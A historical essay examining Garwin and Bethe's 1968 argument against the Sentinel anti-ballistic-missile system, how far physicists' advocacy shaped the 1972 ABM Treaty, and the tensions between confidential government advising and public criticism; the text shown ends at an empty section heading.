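# Garwin and Bethe's 1968 Article Against Missile Defense as a Model for AI Researchers

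## What Garwin and Bethe argued in March 1968

In March 1968 the American physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. Both men advised the US government on nuclear weapons, and they argued that an enemy could cheaply defeat the missile defense the government had just decided to build. Other physicists took the same case to Congress and the public, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defenses. Whether AI researchers could influence strategic policy in the same way depends on how much the physicists actually influenced policy, how independent they were, and what kind of argument they had.

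### Deterrence and the decision to build Sentinel

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes. The warhead then coasts through space inside a reentry vehicle, a cone with a heat shield that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. The first ICBMs entered service around 1960, and in 1967 neither superpower could stop the other's.

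American policy rested on that fact. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, explained the policy to news editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. His *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967) defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The United States had more than enough weapons to do this. Its forces on alert carried more than 2,200, and McNamara estimated that 400 of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

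An anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. A country with a good one has less to fear from retaliation, so its rival has to find a way to restore the threat. The US Army had been working on such a system since 1955. In late 1966, McNamara recalled in his top-secret *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that President Eisenhower had refused to deploy the Army's first design, Nike-Zeus. McNamara thought that if the country had built it, most of the $13 to $14 billion system would have needed replacing almost before it worked.

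By then the Soviet Union was putting an ABM system around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American one, and Congress had voted about $168 million toward production that McNamara had not requested. President Johnson gave way, and in the same San Francisco speech McNamara announced Sentinel, a "light" ABM system with China as its official target. The next day, Wilson reported the $5 billion price in the Washington Post, in *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*. China had no missile that could reach the United States and would not have one for another 11 years, as Garwin and Gottfried (2005) point out in *Hans in War and Peace*.

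### The two authors

Garwin, who was born in 1928 and died in May 2025, finished a doctorate under Enrico Fermi at 21. He then designed the experimental device that proved the principle of the hydrogen bomb in November 1952, exploding with the force of ten million tons of TNT (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, *Remembering Richard Garwin*, 2025). He joined IBM that year under an agreement that let him spend up to a third of his time advising the government. He sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), the panel of outside scientists that advised US presidents from 1957 to 1973. His terms ran from 1962 to 1965 and from 1969 to 1972, so the article appeared between them. By then he was also a member of JASON, a group of scientists who give the government independent technical advice.

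Bethe was a generation older. He was a German refugee who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1950 he publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. A year later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way to make it work, and Bethe, assuming that the Soviets would find it too, went back to help build it. He was one of PSAC's first members, and he won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1967.

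According to Garwin and Gottfried, Bethe had decided to publicly oppose a deployment before McNamara announced one. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, urged Garwin and Bethe to publish their analyses, and they did so after a security review.

### How Sentinel was to work

The system started with a handful of very large Perimeter Acquisition Radars, which would search for warheads coming over the Arctic. A warhead travels about five miles a second, so one 2,000 miles away will land in under seven minutes. In that time, computers would have to calculate its path and launch an interceptor, which a smaller Missile Site Radar would then guide.

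Sentinel had two interceptors. Spartan, the long-range one, was for area defense, which meant intercepting warheads above the atmosphere to cover a whole region. McNamara put its range at over 400 nautical miles and thought about a dozen batteries could provide some coverage of the entire country. Sprint was for terminal defense, close to what it protected. It could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds and would intercept warheads inside the atmosphere, within about 25 miles of its launcher. The light system McNamara sketched for Johnson had 480 Spartans, and its Sprints guarded radars and missile silos, leaving cities with only Spartan.

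Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads because guidance at the time was not accurate enough to ensure a direct hit. In space there is no air to carry a blast wave, but X-rays from a nuclear explosion travel a long way because there is no air to absorb them. When they strike a reentry vehicle, they heat its skin so abruptly that the surface boils off, and the recoil sends a shock wave inward that can crack the heat shield or tear it loose. The damaged vehicle then burns up as it falls. Lower down, the air absorbs X-rays within a few meters, so a defensive warhead must destroy its target with neutrons and blast instead. X-ray intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the range at which an interceptor can destroy a reentry vehicle depends heavily on how well the vehicle is hardened. By McNamara's figures, Spartan could destroy an unhardened vehicle 10 to 100 miles away, but a hardened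 one only 5 to 10 miles away.

### Getting past an area defense

Garwin and Bethe began with the attacker's advantage in timing. The United States would spend years building Sentinel and had already publicized how it worked, so an attacker could study the defense before settling the design of its own missiles. Garwin and Bethe found it hard to believe that China would spend money on ICBMs and thermonuclear warheads and then leave them vulnerable to the one defense the missiles were sure to meet.

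American efforts to get past Soviet defenses supported the same conclusion. McNamara told Johnson that the United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on penetration aids, which are decoys, metal wires, jammers and similar devices that help warheads get past a defense. He was confident that the United States could already counter anything the Soviets were likely to deploy.

Penetration aids work best in space because, without air resistance, a balloon and a one-ton warhead follow the same path. Radar cannot measure their mass, so unless the defense can find a subtler difference between them, it has to shoot at every object that might be a warhead. The attacker can also make them harder to tell apart by disguising the real warhead as a decoy.

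Garwin and Bethe used the example of wires to show how little an attacker needs to hide a warhead from radar. A wire reflects radar best when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so half-meter wires suit a radar with a wavelength of one meter. They calculated that 100 million such wires would weigh about 200 kilograms, which an ICBM can carry along with its warhead. Each wire would weigh two milligrams and, if made of copper, be about a fortieth of a millimeter thick. Tumbling wires of this length have an average radar cross section of roughly 0.15 square meters each, and that of a reentry vehicle seen nose-on may be no larger, so the radar cannot be used to locate the warhead within the cloud of wires.

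The defense could try to blow up the whole cloud, and Spartan's long X-ray range made this a serious option, but the attacker could defeat it by spreading the wires widely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the wires fill a sphere 30 miles in radius and that a Spartan destroys a hardened warhead anywhere within 10 miles. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the defense would need at least 27 Spartans to clear the space around one warhead, out of 480 for the entire country.

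A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere also blacks out radar by creating a region that radar waves cannot get through. An attacker can cause this deliberately by detonating one warhead ahead of the others, and the defense's own interceptors can cause it by accident. Blackout affects higher radar frequencies less, but a long-range radar gets more expensive as its frequency rises, which, McNamara noted, limited how high the designers could go. He admitted that nobody knew how many explosions it would take to black out the American radars. He was even blunter about decoys, writing that discrimination "will always remain an unresolved issue."

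McNamara and his critics largely agreed on the physics but disagreed about China. McNamara estimated that an attack with 25 Chinese missiles would kill five million Americans without a defense and none with a light one; for 75 missiles the figures were ten million and one million. Garwin and Bethe thought the light system would add little or nothing to the deterrent China already faced, the certainty of American retaliation. Penetration aids probably explain the disagreement. Sentinel might well stop most of China's first missiles if they carried no such aids, but it might stop few if they came with wires and balloons. Physics establishes that the wires would work, but it cannot establish whether Chinese engineers would have them ready in time. China had no ICBM yet, so there was no evidence to settle that question.

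The attacker also faces uncertainty, because it cannot test its decoys against the real defense and might hesitate to trust them. It could respond by building more missiles.

### Going around a terminal defense

Sprint was a good answer to wires and balloons. The atmosphere slows light objects and burns them up while the heavy warhead keeps going, so the defense can wait a few seconds and shoot at what is left. Garwin and Bethe therefore based their case against terminal defense on the limited area it could protect. A Sprint battery covers a patch of ground about 50 miles across, and the defender has to choose those patches years ahead. The attacker can hit somewhere else, since it doesn't have to choose its targets until the day of the attack. It can also, as McNamara observed, explode warheads on the ground outside the defended area and let the wind carry the fallout in.

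Garwin and Bethe borrowed a comparison from Charles Herzfeld, a physicist who had directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. If New York, with 10 million people, were defended so well that an attacker needed 50 warheads to destroy it, each warhead would account for 200,000 people. An attacker who ranks targets by deaths per warhead would then find an undefended city of 200,000, which one warhead can destroy, exactly as attractive as New York. For that attacker, defending New York would mainly shift the attack to smaller cities.

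By the same calculation, limiting the attacker to 200,000 deaths per warhead requires defending every larger city in proportion to its size, so that destroying a city of two million takes ten warheads. Even then, 100 warheads could kill up to 20 million people. Reducing the deaths further would require strengthening every existing defense and building new ones around smaller towns. This reasoning is arithmetic and hard to fault if the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible. An attacker set on destroying a particular city would still need enough warheads to overcome that city's defense.

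### The price of offense and defense

Offense ought to be cheaper than defense if the defender must protect every target and the attacker can concentrate on a few. Garwin and Bethe said it was, and much of their argument rested on this claim, because a rival that can cancel a defense for less than it cost has every reason to do so. However, the claim depends on cost estimates, and those in circulation came largely from McNamara.

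In his secret memorandum, McNamara gave a more complicated answer than the public debate did. He asked what the Soviets would have to spend to offset each dollar the United States spent on ABM, assuming they responded with ICBMs on mobile launchers. The result depended on how many American deaths Soviet planners thought they needed to be able to threaten.

| American deaths the Soviets think will deter (millions) | Soviet cost of offsetting each US dollar spent on ABM |
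|---|---|
| 22 | $0.25 |
| 33 | $0.50 |
| 44 | $1.00 |
| 55 | $1.25 |
| 66 | $1.67 |

Offense costs much less than defense at the top of the table but more at the bottom. The 66 million deaths at the bottom would have been about a third of the American population, close to the share of the Soviet population that McNamara said 400 American weapons would kill. A Soviet planner who wanted to match that threat would have had to spend more than the Americans spent on defense.

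But mobile missiles were only one possible reply, and probably not the cheapest. McNamara also expected the American system to cost 50 to 100 percent more than estimated. If his ratios used the uncorrected prices, doubling the American cost lowers even the last row to about 83 cents. On balance, the physicists' claim looks right for the cases that mattered most, but it depended on particular weapons and prices, and new technology could have changed it.

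The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also raised a moral objection when McNamara presented the cost comparison to him in June 1967. He said that a defense might well cost more than an offense, but that its purpose was to save lives.

### The Soviet reply and the pressure for more

Garwin and Bethe expected a rival to answer a defense by adding warheads, which would leave both countries poorer and no safer. McNamara shared this view, predicting in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) that the Soviets would enlarge their offensive forces until they had cancelled out a heavy American system.

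McNamara privately estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill 100 million Americans if the United States had no missile defense. A $10 billion ABM system covering the whole country thinly and 25 cities more thickly would cut the toll to 15 million if the Soviets did nothing. If they responded with 200 mobile missiles, it would rise back to 90 million. Nearly the whole benefit of the system therefore depended on whether the Soviets responded, which McNamara called a virtual certainty. Perhaps the best evidence for his forecast was the United States' own behavior. When the Soviets built their defense around Moscow, Garwin and Gottfried write, the United States aimed additional missiles at the city.

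None of this applied directly to Sentinel, which was too thin to worry Moscow much. But Garwin and Bethe warned that a light system costing over $5 billion would encourage the illusion that effective defense was possible, and would lead almost inevitably to demands for a heavy one costing $40 billion or more. McNamara had said nearly the same when he announced Sentinel. *The Wrong Race*, a 1967 newspaper editorial, quoted his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it into a heavy Soviet-oriented ABM system." In the memorandum he had guessed that people in places like Tampa, Birmingham and Sacramento would ask why their taxes were protecting New York and Washington but not them, and that the bill would climb to about $40 billion over ten years. McNamara had watched Congress vote money he had not asked for, and his reading of American politics was shrewd. But Garwin and Bethe were physicists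 with no special authority on politics, and they could cite nothing firmer than his opinion and their own.

Garwin and Bethe's closing claim, that an arms build-up makes war more likely, was even further from their expertise. Larger arsenals would clearly make a war more destructive, but not necessarily more likely. One could argue that bigger forces on both sides make a successful first strike harder and so leave each side less tempted to try one. A reader could accept every calculation in the article and still reject this claim, because facts about X-rays and radar have no bearing on it.

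### What the authors left open

Garwin and Bethe described their countermeasures in general terms. They did not estimate what fraction of an attack Sentinel would stop, and did not need to, because they argued that a determined enemy had several cheap ways through and the defense would have to close them all. They also did not claim that missile defense was useless for every purpose. In 1969 Time's *The ABM* reported that Bethe thought Sentinel's components were well designed and that Sprints could reasonably protect the silos of Minuteman, the main American ICBM, although he doubted that any defense could tell warheads from decoys. The two positions are consistent because a silo defense can succeed by saving only half the silos, whose missiles can still retaliate, whereas saving only half of New York would be a failure.

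Garwin and Bethe also used only nonsecret information. This did little to limit their strategic argument, because the Pentagon's estimates of deaths with and without an ABM system were public and much debated, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period records, and McNamara used such figures every year in his statements to Congress. It limited their technical argument more. Readers could check the weight of the wires or the division behind Herzfeld's comparison themselves, but they could not look up how American decoys had performed in tests or how far from a Spartan a real warhead would survive. On those points, they had to trust that two men who had seen the classified results would not publish a conclusion the results contradicted. Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, called the article a "physics-based public summary" of work that he and Bethe had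 been doing as government advisers on PSAC's Strategic Military Panel since 1957.

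## Whether the physicists' campaign led to the ABM Treaty

On 26 May 1972, four years after the article appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It let each country defend its capital and one field of ICBMs. A 1974 protocol cut that to one site each, with 100 interceptors. The physicist Frank von Hippel points out in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024) that this was hardly a significant number when each country was on its way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles. The physicists had wanted roughly this kind of agreement for years, but it is much less clear that they brought it about.

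### The case for the physicists

Lisbeth Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, credits Garwin and Bethe with laying out the technical and political arguments against missile defense for both the public and experts. Other scientists then took those arguments to the places where Sentinel would go. The Army planned to put 13 of 17 interceptor sites near major cities, and scientists at Argonne National Laboratory learned that one was coming to the Chicago area. They wrote fact sheets, gave talks and briefed reporters. When Defense Department officials came to explain the project, they met an angry audience that already knew the counterarguments. The officials regarded the meetings as a disaster.

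Physicists played major roles in opposing Sentinel in other cities too, and Gronlund attributes its cancellation in March 1969 to this opposition. She also thinks the article helped persuade Soviet scientists, who had at first rejected the idea that defenses were dangerous. In her account, all this activity led to the ABM Treaty.

The congressional hearings, which she leaves out, strengthen her case. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no witness against the administration's ABM proposals, and Primack and von Hippel (1974) write in *Advice and Dissent* that this was the committee's usual practice. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, then set up a subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee that would hear the critics. In March 1969 Bethe testified against the system, as did James Killian and George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's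 science advisers, and Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering.

These witnesses argued that even Chinese missiles could get through and that deployment could start a new arms race. As the debate went on, opponents relied more on the first argument, hoping that a technical case would appeal to senators of any political persuasion. Supporters of deployment barely contested it. Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary, had suggested three scientists who testified in favor, but none of them tried to rebut the technical objections. The article seems to have helped the opponents. In von Hippel's view, it made the subject accessible to members of Congress who had become interested because of the protests.

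Much of this history comes from people who took part in the campaign or in the efforts that followed it. Gronlund co-wrote a report on a scientists' boycott of missile-defense research in 1986, and von Hippel later chaired the Federation of American Scientists, which had opposed Sentinel. They know the campaign well, but they also have some reason to remember it as important.

### What the government decided

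Eisenhower and Kennedy had both refused to deploy an ABM system after consulting their science advisers. In 1967 McNamara tried to persuade Johnson to do the same. He brought in the seven men who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. All except John Foster, the research director then in office, told the president not to build it.

Some of the most senior scientists in the country put the case against missile defense to President Johnson in person, but he was not impressed. On 14 September Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defense an issue in the 1968 campaign, and four days later McNamara announced Sentinel. Primack and von Hippel call Sentinel "a Republican-oriented system" and conclude that its real target was neither China nor the Soviet Union. By the time Garwin and Bethe took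 their case to the public, it had already failed to persuade the president.

Public pressure had some effect on the next administration. Laird halted Sentinel on 6 February 1969, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the purpose was "to pull the teeth of public criticism." On 14 March Nixon announced Safeguard, which would have up to twelve sites. The first two would guard Minuteman missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. Nixon had changed the name and moved the sites, but Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, a study of the Nixon archives, found little technical difference between the two systems.

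A few days before the announcement, Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that even the modified system would lose in the Senate by 58 votes to 42. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor. The count had moved toward the administration during the months when the scientists were testifying, which makes it harder to credit them with the close vote, even though Congress had spent years pressing reluctant presidents to build an ABM system and now almost refused one. But Nixon was lobbying senators hard, so the testimony may still have kept the margin down.

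The physicists' case looks better over the next two years. Congress kept paying for Safeguard, but by early 1971 it had approved only four sites, all guarding missile fields. It never approved the nationwide population defense that Nixon wanted. This matches the distinction Bethe had drawn between defending silos and defending cities.

It also matches what officials were telling each other. Kissinger warned Nixon in March 1969 that the system could cope with accidental launches, early Chinese attacks and little else. At the end of that year, a Pentagon review listed China's technological progress as a serious technical argument against area defense, which was essentially Garwin and Bethe's point. In April 1970, Bell Laboratories, Safeguard's main contractor, told the administration that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little militarily. According to one Army analysis,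 the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack.

By 1970 the technical critics had largely won the argument inside the government, but Nixon still asked for more sites. The officials who agreed with the critics probably did not get their views from a magazine article. The Army and the president's science advisers had been studying the same problems for years, and according to Spinardi the advisers drew partly on the Army's views.

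### Residents near the sites

The local protests were about having nuclear warheads nearby rather than about decoys. Sentinel's long-range interceptors carried warheads 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and people in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities worried that one might explode by accident. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the bases would be "megaton magnets," drawing Soviet missiles toward the cities they were supposed to protect.

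Von Hippel has sometimes given these residents most of the credit. In his obituary of Garwin, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* (Peace Magazine, 2025), he writes that Nixon had to negotiate a treaty because the public opposed nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs, and he does not mention the *Scientific American* article.

The local protests explain why Nixon moved the sites away from cities in March 1969, but not why half the Senate still voted against the system in August, when the first interceptors were going to the northern plains. Some senators no doubt voted no because of the cost or because Vietnam had disillusioned them with the Pentagon. But the scientists' objections applied as much to a site in North Dakota as to one outside Chicago, so even senators whose constituents weren't protesting could cite them.

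The protesters and the physicists probably needed each other. Few senators would have sought out physicists if the public hadn't protested, and moving the sites might have ended the matter without the physicists' involvement. Primack and von Hippel write that the ABM fight required large numbers of citizens as well as scientists because the critics were attacking a policy worth billions of dollars.

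### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

If Nixon built Safeguard only to trade it away, as he claims in his memoirs, the physicists who tried to stop it in 1969 nearly deprived him of what he needed to get a treaty. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, also recalled Nixon telling him just after the announcement that he needed the system "as a bargaining chip with the Russians."

Spinardi found no definitive archival evidence either way, but he doubts that Nixon wanted Safeguard only to trade it away. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a complete ban on ABM systems was probably not in the American interest. Nixon also kept pushing for defense of the population, the part of Safeguard that Congress liked least, which would have been an odd way to protect a system he wanted only for bargaining. Spinardi cites Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American negotiating team, who thought that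 Nixon personally favored deployment and became readier to trade the system after the 1969 debate showed that political support would not last.

The negotiations do not seem to have followed a plan. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to one site around its capital, and the Soviets promptly accepted. Their acceptance was awkward because the United States was not building a site at Washington and the Senate did not want one. The Americans next proposed a total ban. In January 1971 Kissinger complained that the administration was "justifying a missile defense which won't work" while negotiating for another it did not want. In March Nixon decided to ask to keep four missile-field sites while the Soviets kept their one at Moscow, which the Soviets called "manifestly inequitable." The final terms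 grew out of a Soviet proposal that Washington had at first rejected.

In Garthoff's version, the physicists did contribute, but indirectly. They helped make Safeguard politically difficult, and Nixon became willing to give up most of it. But they had been trying to stop it altogether, and if one more senator had voted with them, the United States might have gone to Helsinki with less to offer. Nobody can say whether the Soviets would still have agreed to limits.

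### How the Soviets came to agree

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Kosygin, told McNamara that missile defenses save lives. A year later Moscow agreed to negotiate limits on them. Some of the credit may belong to the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. Pugwash is the classic example of Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial policy talks between people from rival countries. In 1964 a smaller Soviet-American study group grew out of it, organized by Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

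The American scientists brought two arguments to these meetings. The first was the familiar one that a rival would answer a defense with more warheads. The second was that defenses able to stop a small attack but not a full one would give each country a reason to strike first in a crisis. Whichever country did so would destroy many of its enemy's missiles on the ground, and its defense would then face only a weakened retaliation. Each side would know this about the other, and so would want to fire before the other did. This was a strange argument to bring to Soviet listeners, since Soviet military doctrine at the time still called for striking first if an American attack seemed imminent.

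The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that these meetings significantly influenced Soviet policy. There is good evidence that they changed some scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply skeptical of the American case in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion program, later helped persuade their government. Jeremy Stone, an American mathematician who later directed the Federation of American Scientists, traveled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*.

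It is harder to show that the scientists then changed their leaders' minds. Evangelista points out that the scientists had personal and institutional ties to the small group around the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that decided arms control policy. The government followed the talks closely. Political leaders noticed when a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defense at a conference in 1967, and Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. Later, Soviet negotiators justified limits on defenses with the same strategic reasoning the American scientists had used. But there is very little evidence that any scientist pressed the case directly with a leader, perhaps because so much about Soviet policymaking remained secret. The negotiators may also have adopted the Americans' reasoning because it was a convenient way to show they wanted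 a deal.

One Soviet document does credit the talks, a report to the Academy on Pugwash's first fifteen years that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972 and that Evangelista (2023) quotes in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty among six agreements that had come out of Pugwash proposals, including the Nonproliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. However, he was describing the achievements of a movement he had helped to lead. The report is good evidence that he believed the talks had contributed to the treaty, but weaker evidence that they influenced Brezhnev's actions.

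The main rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had stopped expecting much from missile defense. Their system around Moscow was designed to stop only six or seven incoming missiles and was "hopelessly inadequate," according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). Soviet leaders also wanted some arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. If all their technical advisers had given up on defense, the leaders would have lost almost nothing by limiting it, and would have signed a treaty whether or not they accepted the American theory of crises. If some advisers still hoped for a system that worked, the leaders needed a reason to give up that hope, and the scientists' argument is the best candidate.

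Evangelista believes such hopes persisted. On the surviving evidence, the two possibilities are about equally likely. Even the Soviets' quick acceptance of the capitals-only offer in 1970 does not show which is correct, because the offer let them keep their only system.

The article does not seem to have mattered much in Moscow in either case. The head of the Pugwash delegation changed his mind four years before it appeared. Gronlund says that it influenced Soviet scientists but gives no evidence beyond a reference to the article. One known Soviet reader was Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. According to Garwin's *Sakharov In Arms Control* (2021), Sakharov referred to the article in his 1968 essay on coexistence and intellectual freedom.

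Sakharov did not need persuading, though. In *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* (1999), his widow, Elena Bonner, recalled that he had written to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1967, urging it to accept an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defenses. The committee refused to let him open a public discussion. He published the essay in the West the next year, and Bonner knew of no evidence that it had affected the decision to negotiate. There also seems to be no direct evidence that Soviet policymakers read Garwin and Bethe's article.

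### Missile defense after 1972

The treaty did not stop the growth in warheads that the physicists had hoped to prevent. In the early 1960s the Pentagon had started a major program to put several warheads on each missile so that it could overwhelm any Soviet defense. This led to the MIRV, a missile whose warheads can each go to a different target. MIRVs were partly a response to a second, larger ABM system that American officials in 1966 believed the Soviets were building beyond Moscow. That system turned out to be a defense against aircraft. Both countries kept deploying MIRVs through the 1970s, and the Soviet stockpile did not peak until the mid-1980s. Garwin and Bethe had said that defenses would provoke more warheads, and in the American case the prospect of a defense was enough to do so.

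Their prediction that a light system would lead almost inevitably to demands for a heavy one was much less accurate. The Army finished its single Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in the autumn of 1975, after the country had spent over $30 billion (in 2010 dollars) on the system. Within days the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. Spinardi takes this as evidence against the common belief that big weapons programs become unstoppable once construction starts. The treaty contributed considerably to the shutdown, since it prevented the single site from growing into a larger system.

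In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a new defense that would use satellites and lasers. Garwin and Bethe replied in the same magazine, this time with the physicists Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984) argued that the program was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would trigger a major expansion of the arms race. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged not to take SDI money.

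Gronlund credits this opposition with weakening the program politically. President Clinton ended it in 1993, before it had gone beyond research and development. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so it is hard to know how much the scientists contributed. Clinton's decision in 2000 not to deploy a smaller system of ground-based interceptors may be a better example of scientists' influence. Five months earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that Gottfried and Kendall had helped found, had published a report on countermeasures an attacker could use to defeat the system. Clinton cited vulnerability to such countermeasures as one of his reasons.

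That decision lasted less than two years, until President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to deploy the ground-based system. The expected enemy had changed more than the physics had, and supporters now talked about stopping a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. This was a much easier task than stopping a Soviet attack, although scientists continued to doubt that the system could do even that.

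The Trump administration's Golden Dome program has also revived the idea of interceptors in orbit. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) compare the administration's proposal with Reagan's and with one that a Soviet missile official made shortly before Reagan did. Roald Sagdeev directed the Soviet space research institute in the 1980s and led several studies of how Moscow should respond to SDI. The studies recommended against building a Soviet defense and in favor of countermeasures, which would cost much less.

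## Whether government advisers can be independent public critics

The most effective public critics of Sentinel and Safeguard had spent years advising the government on missile defense. Their admirers think this made them worth listening to, because they had seen secret test results that outsiders had not. But advisers who depend on the Pentagon for access, and perhaps for part of their income, may be careful about what they criticize.

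### Confidential advice

PSAC's members advised the president in confidence, and its reports belonged to the White House. It was less clear whether a member could speak publicly about a subject he had privately advised on. Garwin thought he could, and in 1970 he compared himself to a lawyer with several clients. By that analogy, an adviser has to keep the president's secrets but can still work for Congress or the public.

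Garwin could afford this view better than most. IBM paid his salary, so losing his place on a White House panel would have cost him influence but not his living. (IBM sold computers to the military, so he was not entirely independent of the defense budget.)

But a lawyer normally can't act for both sides in the same dispute, and Garwin came close to doing so. He led a review for Nixon of the supersonic transport, an airliner the government was paying to develop, and also criticized the project in public. The administration kept his report secret. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel conclude in *Advising or Legitimizing*, part of *Advice and Dissent*, that DuBridge evidently meant to deceive Representative Henry Reuss about Garwin's findings.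 If so, Garwin had a good reason to speak, because his silence would have helped the administration misrepresent his work.

### How officials used the experts' names

Primack and von Hippel think officials repeatedly cited scientists in public while hiding what those scientists had advised. In the speech announcing Sentinel, for example, McNamara said that the seven advisers he had brought to see Johnson unanimously opposed a heavy defense against the Soviet Union. He did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the light system he was announcing.

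In March 1969 Senator Fulbright asked Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, whether any scientists who were neither contractors nor Pentagon employees supported the ABM system. Laird sent eight names, and Senator Gore invited four of them to testify. Detlev Bronk declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified." Gordon MacDonald, who sat on PSAC, testified but endorsed only a very limited deployment, and only alongside work on a better way to defend missile silos. Gore told MacDonald his conclusion was very similar to that of Donald Hornig, Johnson's former science adviser, who had just testified against Safeguard.

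Primack and von Hippel report that almost all of MacDonald's colleagues on PSAC thought Safeguard was senseless. The administration asked them to keep that opinion confidential, but it apparently let the one member who would say something in the system's favor speak publicly.

David Packard, Laird's deputy, had directed the two-month review that produced Safeguard. On 26 March 1969 Fulbright asked him which scientists with no Pentagon connection he had consulted. Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, the director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and a former chairman of PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Packard could not remember the others and promised to send a list.

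Two days later Panofsky appeared before the same subcommittee. He testified that he had not advised anyone in the government on the Safeguard decision. He and Packard had met by accident at an airport several weeks earlier and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky then explained at length why he thought the decision was unwise, citing engineering, cost and arms control.

Packard's list included the members of PSAC and of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's own advisory committee. When Fulbright asked for details, it turned out that the Pentagon had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced his decision, and had not consulted the board at all during the review. Packard had offered Panofsky's name when a senator asked about independent review. He had not claimed that Panofsky approved of Safeguard, but without Panofsky's testimony the subcommittee would probably have taken this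 as support.

### The O'Neill report

The administration wanted money for more sites in 1970, and this time Foster, the Pentagon's research director, made the case. He told the senators that he had asked a group of scientists, deliberately including opponents of deployment, to review the program. He had instructed them to put politics aside and ask only whether the equipment would do the job the Defense Department wanted. He testified that they had reported that it would.

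The senators asked to see the report, but it was confidential. Foster could not recall everyone on the panel, but he named Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, physicists who had each chaired PSAC's strategic weapons panel after Panofsky. Both wrote to Gore. Goldberger denied that the report took the position Foster had implied, and Drell wrote that Foster had credited the panel with recommendations "that in fact we did not make."

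Gore invited them to testify, and on 29 June Goldberger called Safeguard "spherically senseless," meaning that it made no sense however you looked at it. He thought Safeguard would be irrelevant if the Soviets had enough large, accurate missiles to threaten Minuteman. The Chinese could design their missiles around a defense whose characteristics they knew, or avoid it by attacking Hawaii.

The report became public on 24 July 1970. The panel had a tie to the ABM program through its chairman, Lawrence O'Neill, who ran a research institute that was an ABM contractor. Even so, the panel believed that someone could devise a more cost-effective defense of Minuteman than the next phase of Safeguard. Its members could not agree on how well Safeguard would protect the population from a Chinese attack.

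Foster may have meant only that the radars and interceptors would perform as designed, which Bell Laboratories also believed. But the senators were deciding whether to pay for more of Safeguard, and the panel had told the Pentagon that there was a better way to protect Minuteman.

This episode is probably the best evidence for the value of critics with inside knowledge. While the report was secret, only someone who had served on the panel could contradict Foster with authority. Drell and Goldberger did so without leaking the report, since they only had to deny what he had attributed to them. The episode also shows how much confidentiality protected the administration. PSAC's opposition had stayed private through the summer of 1969, when one more Senate vote would have stopped Safeguard.

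### The end of PSAC

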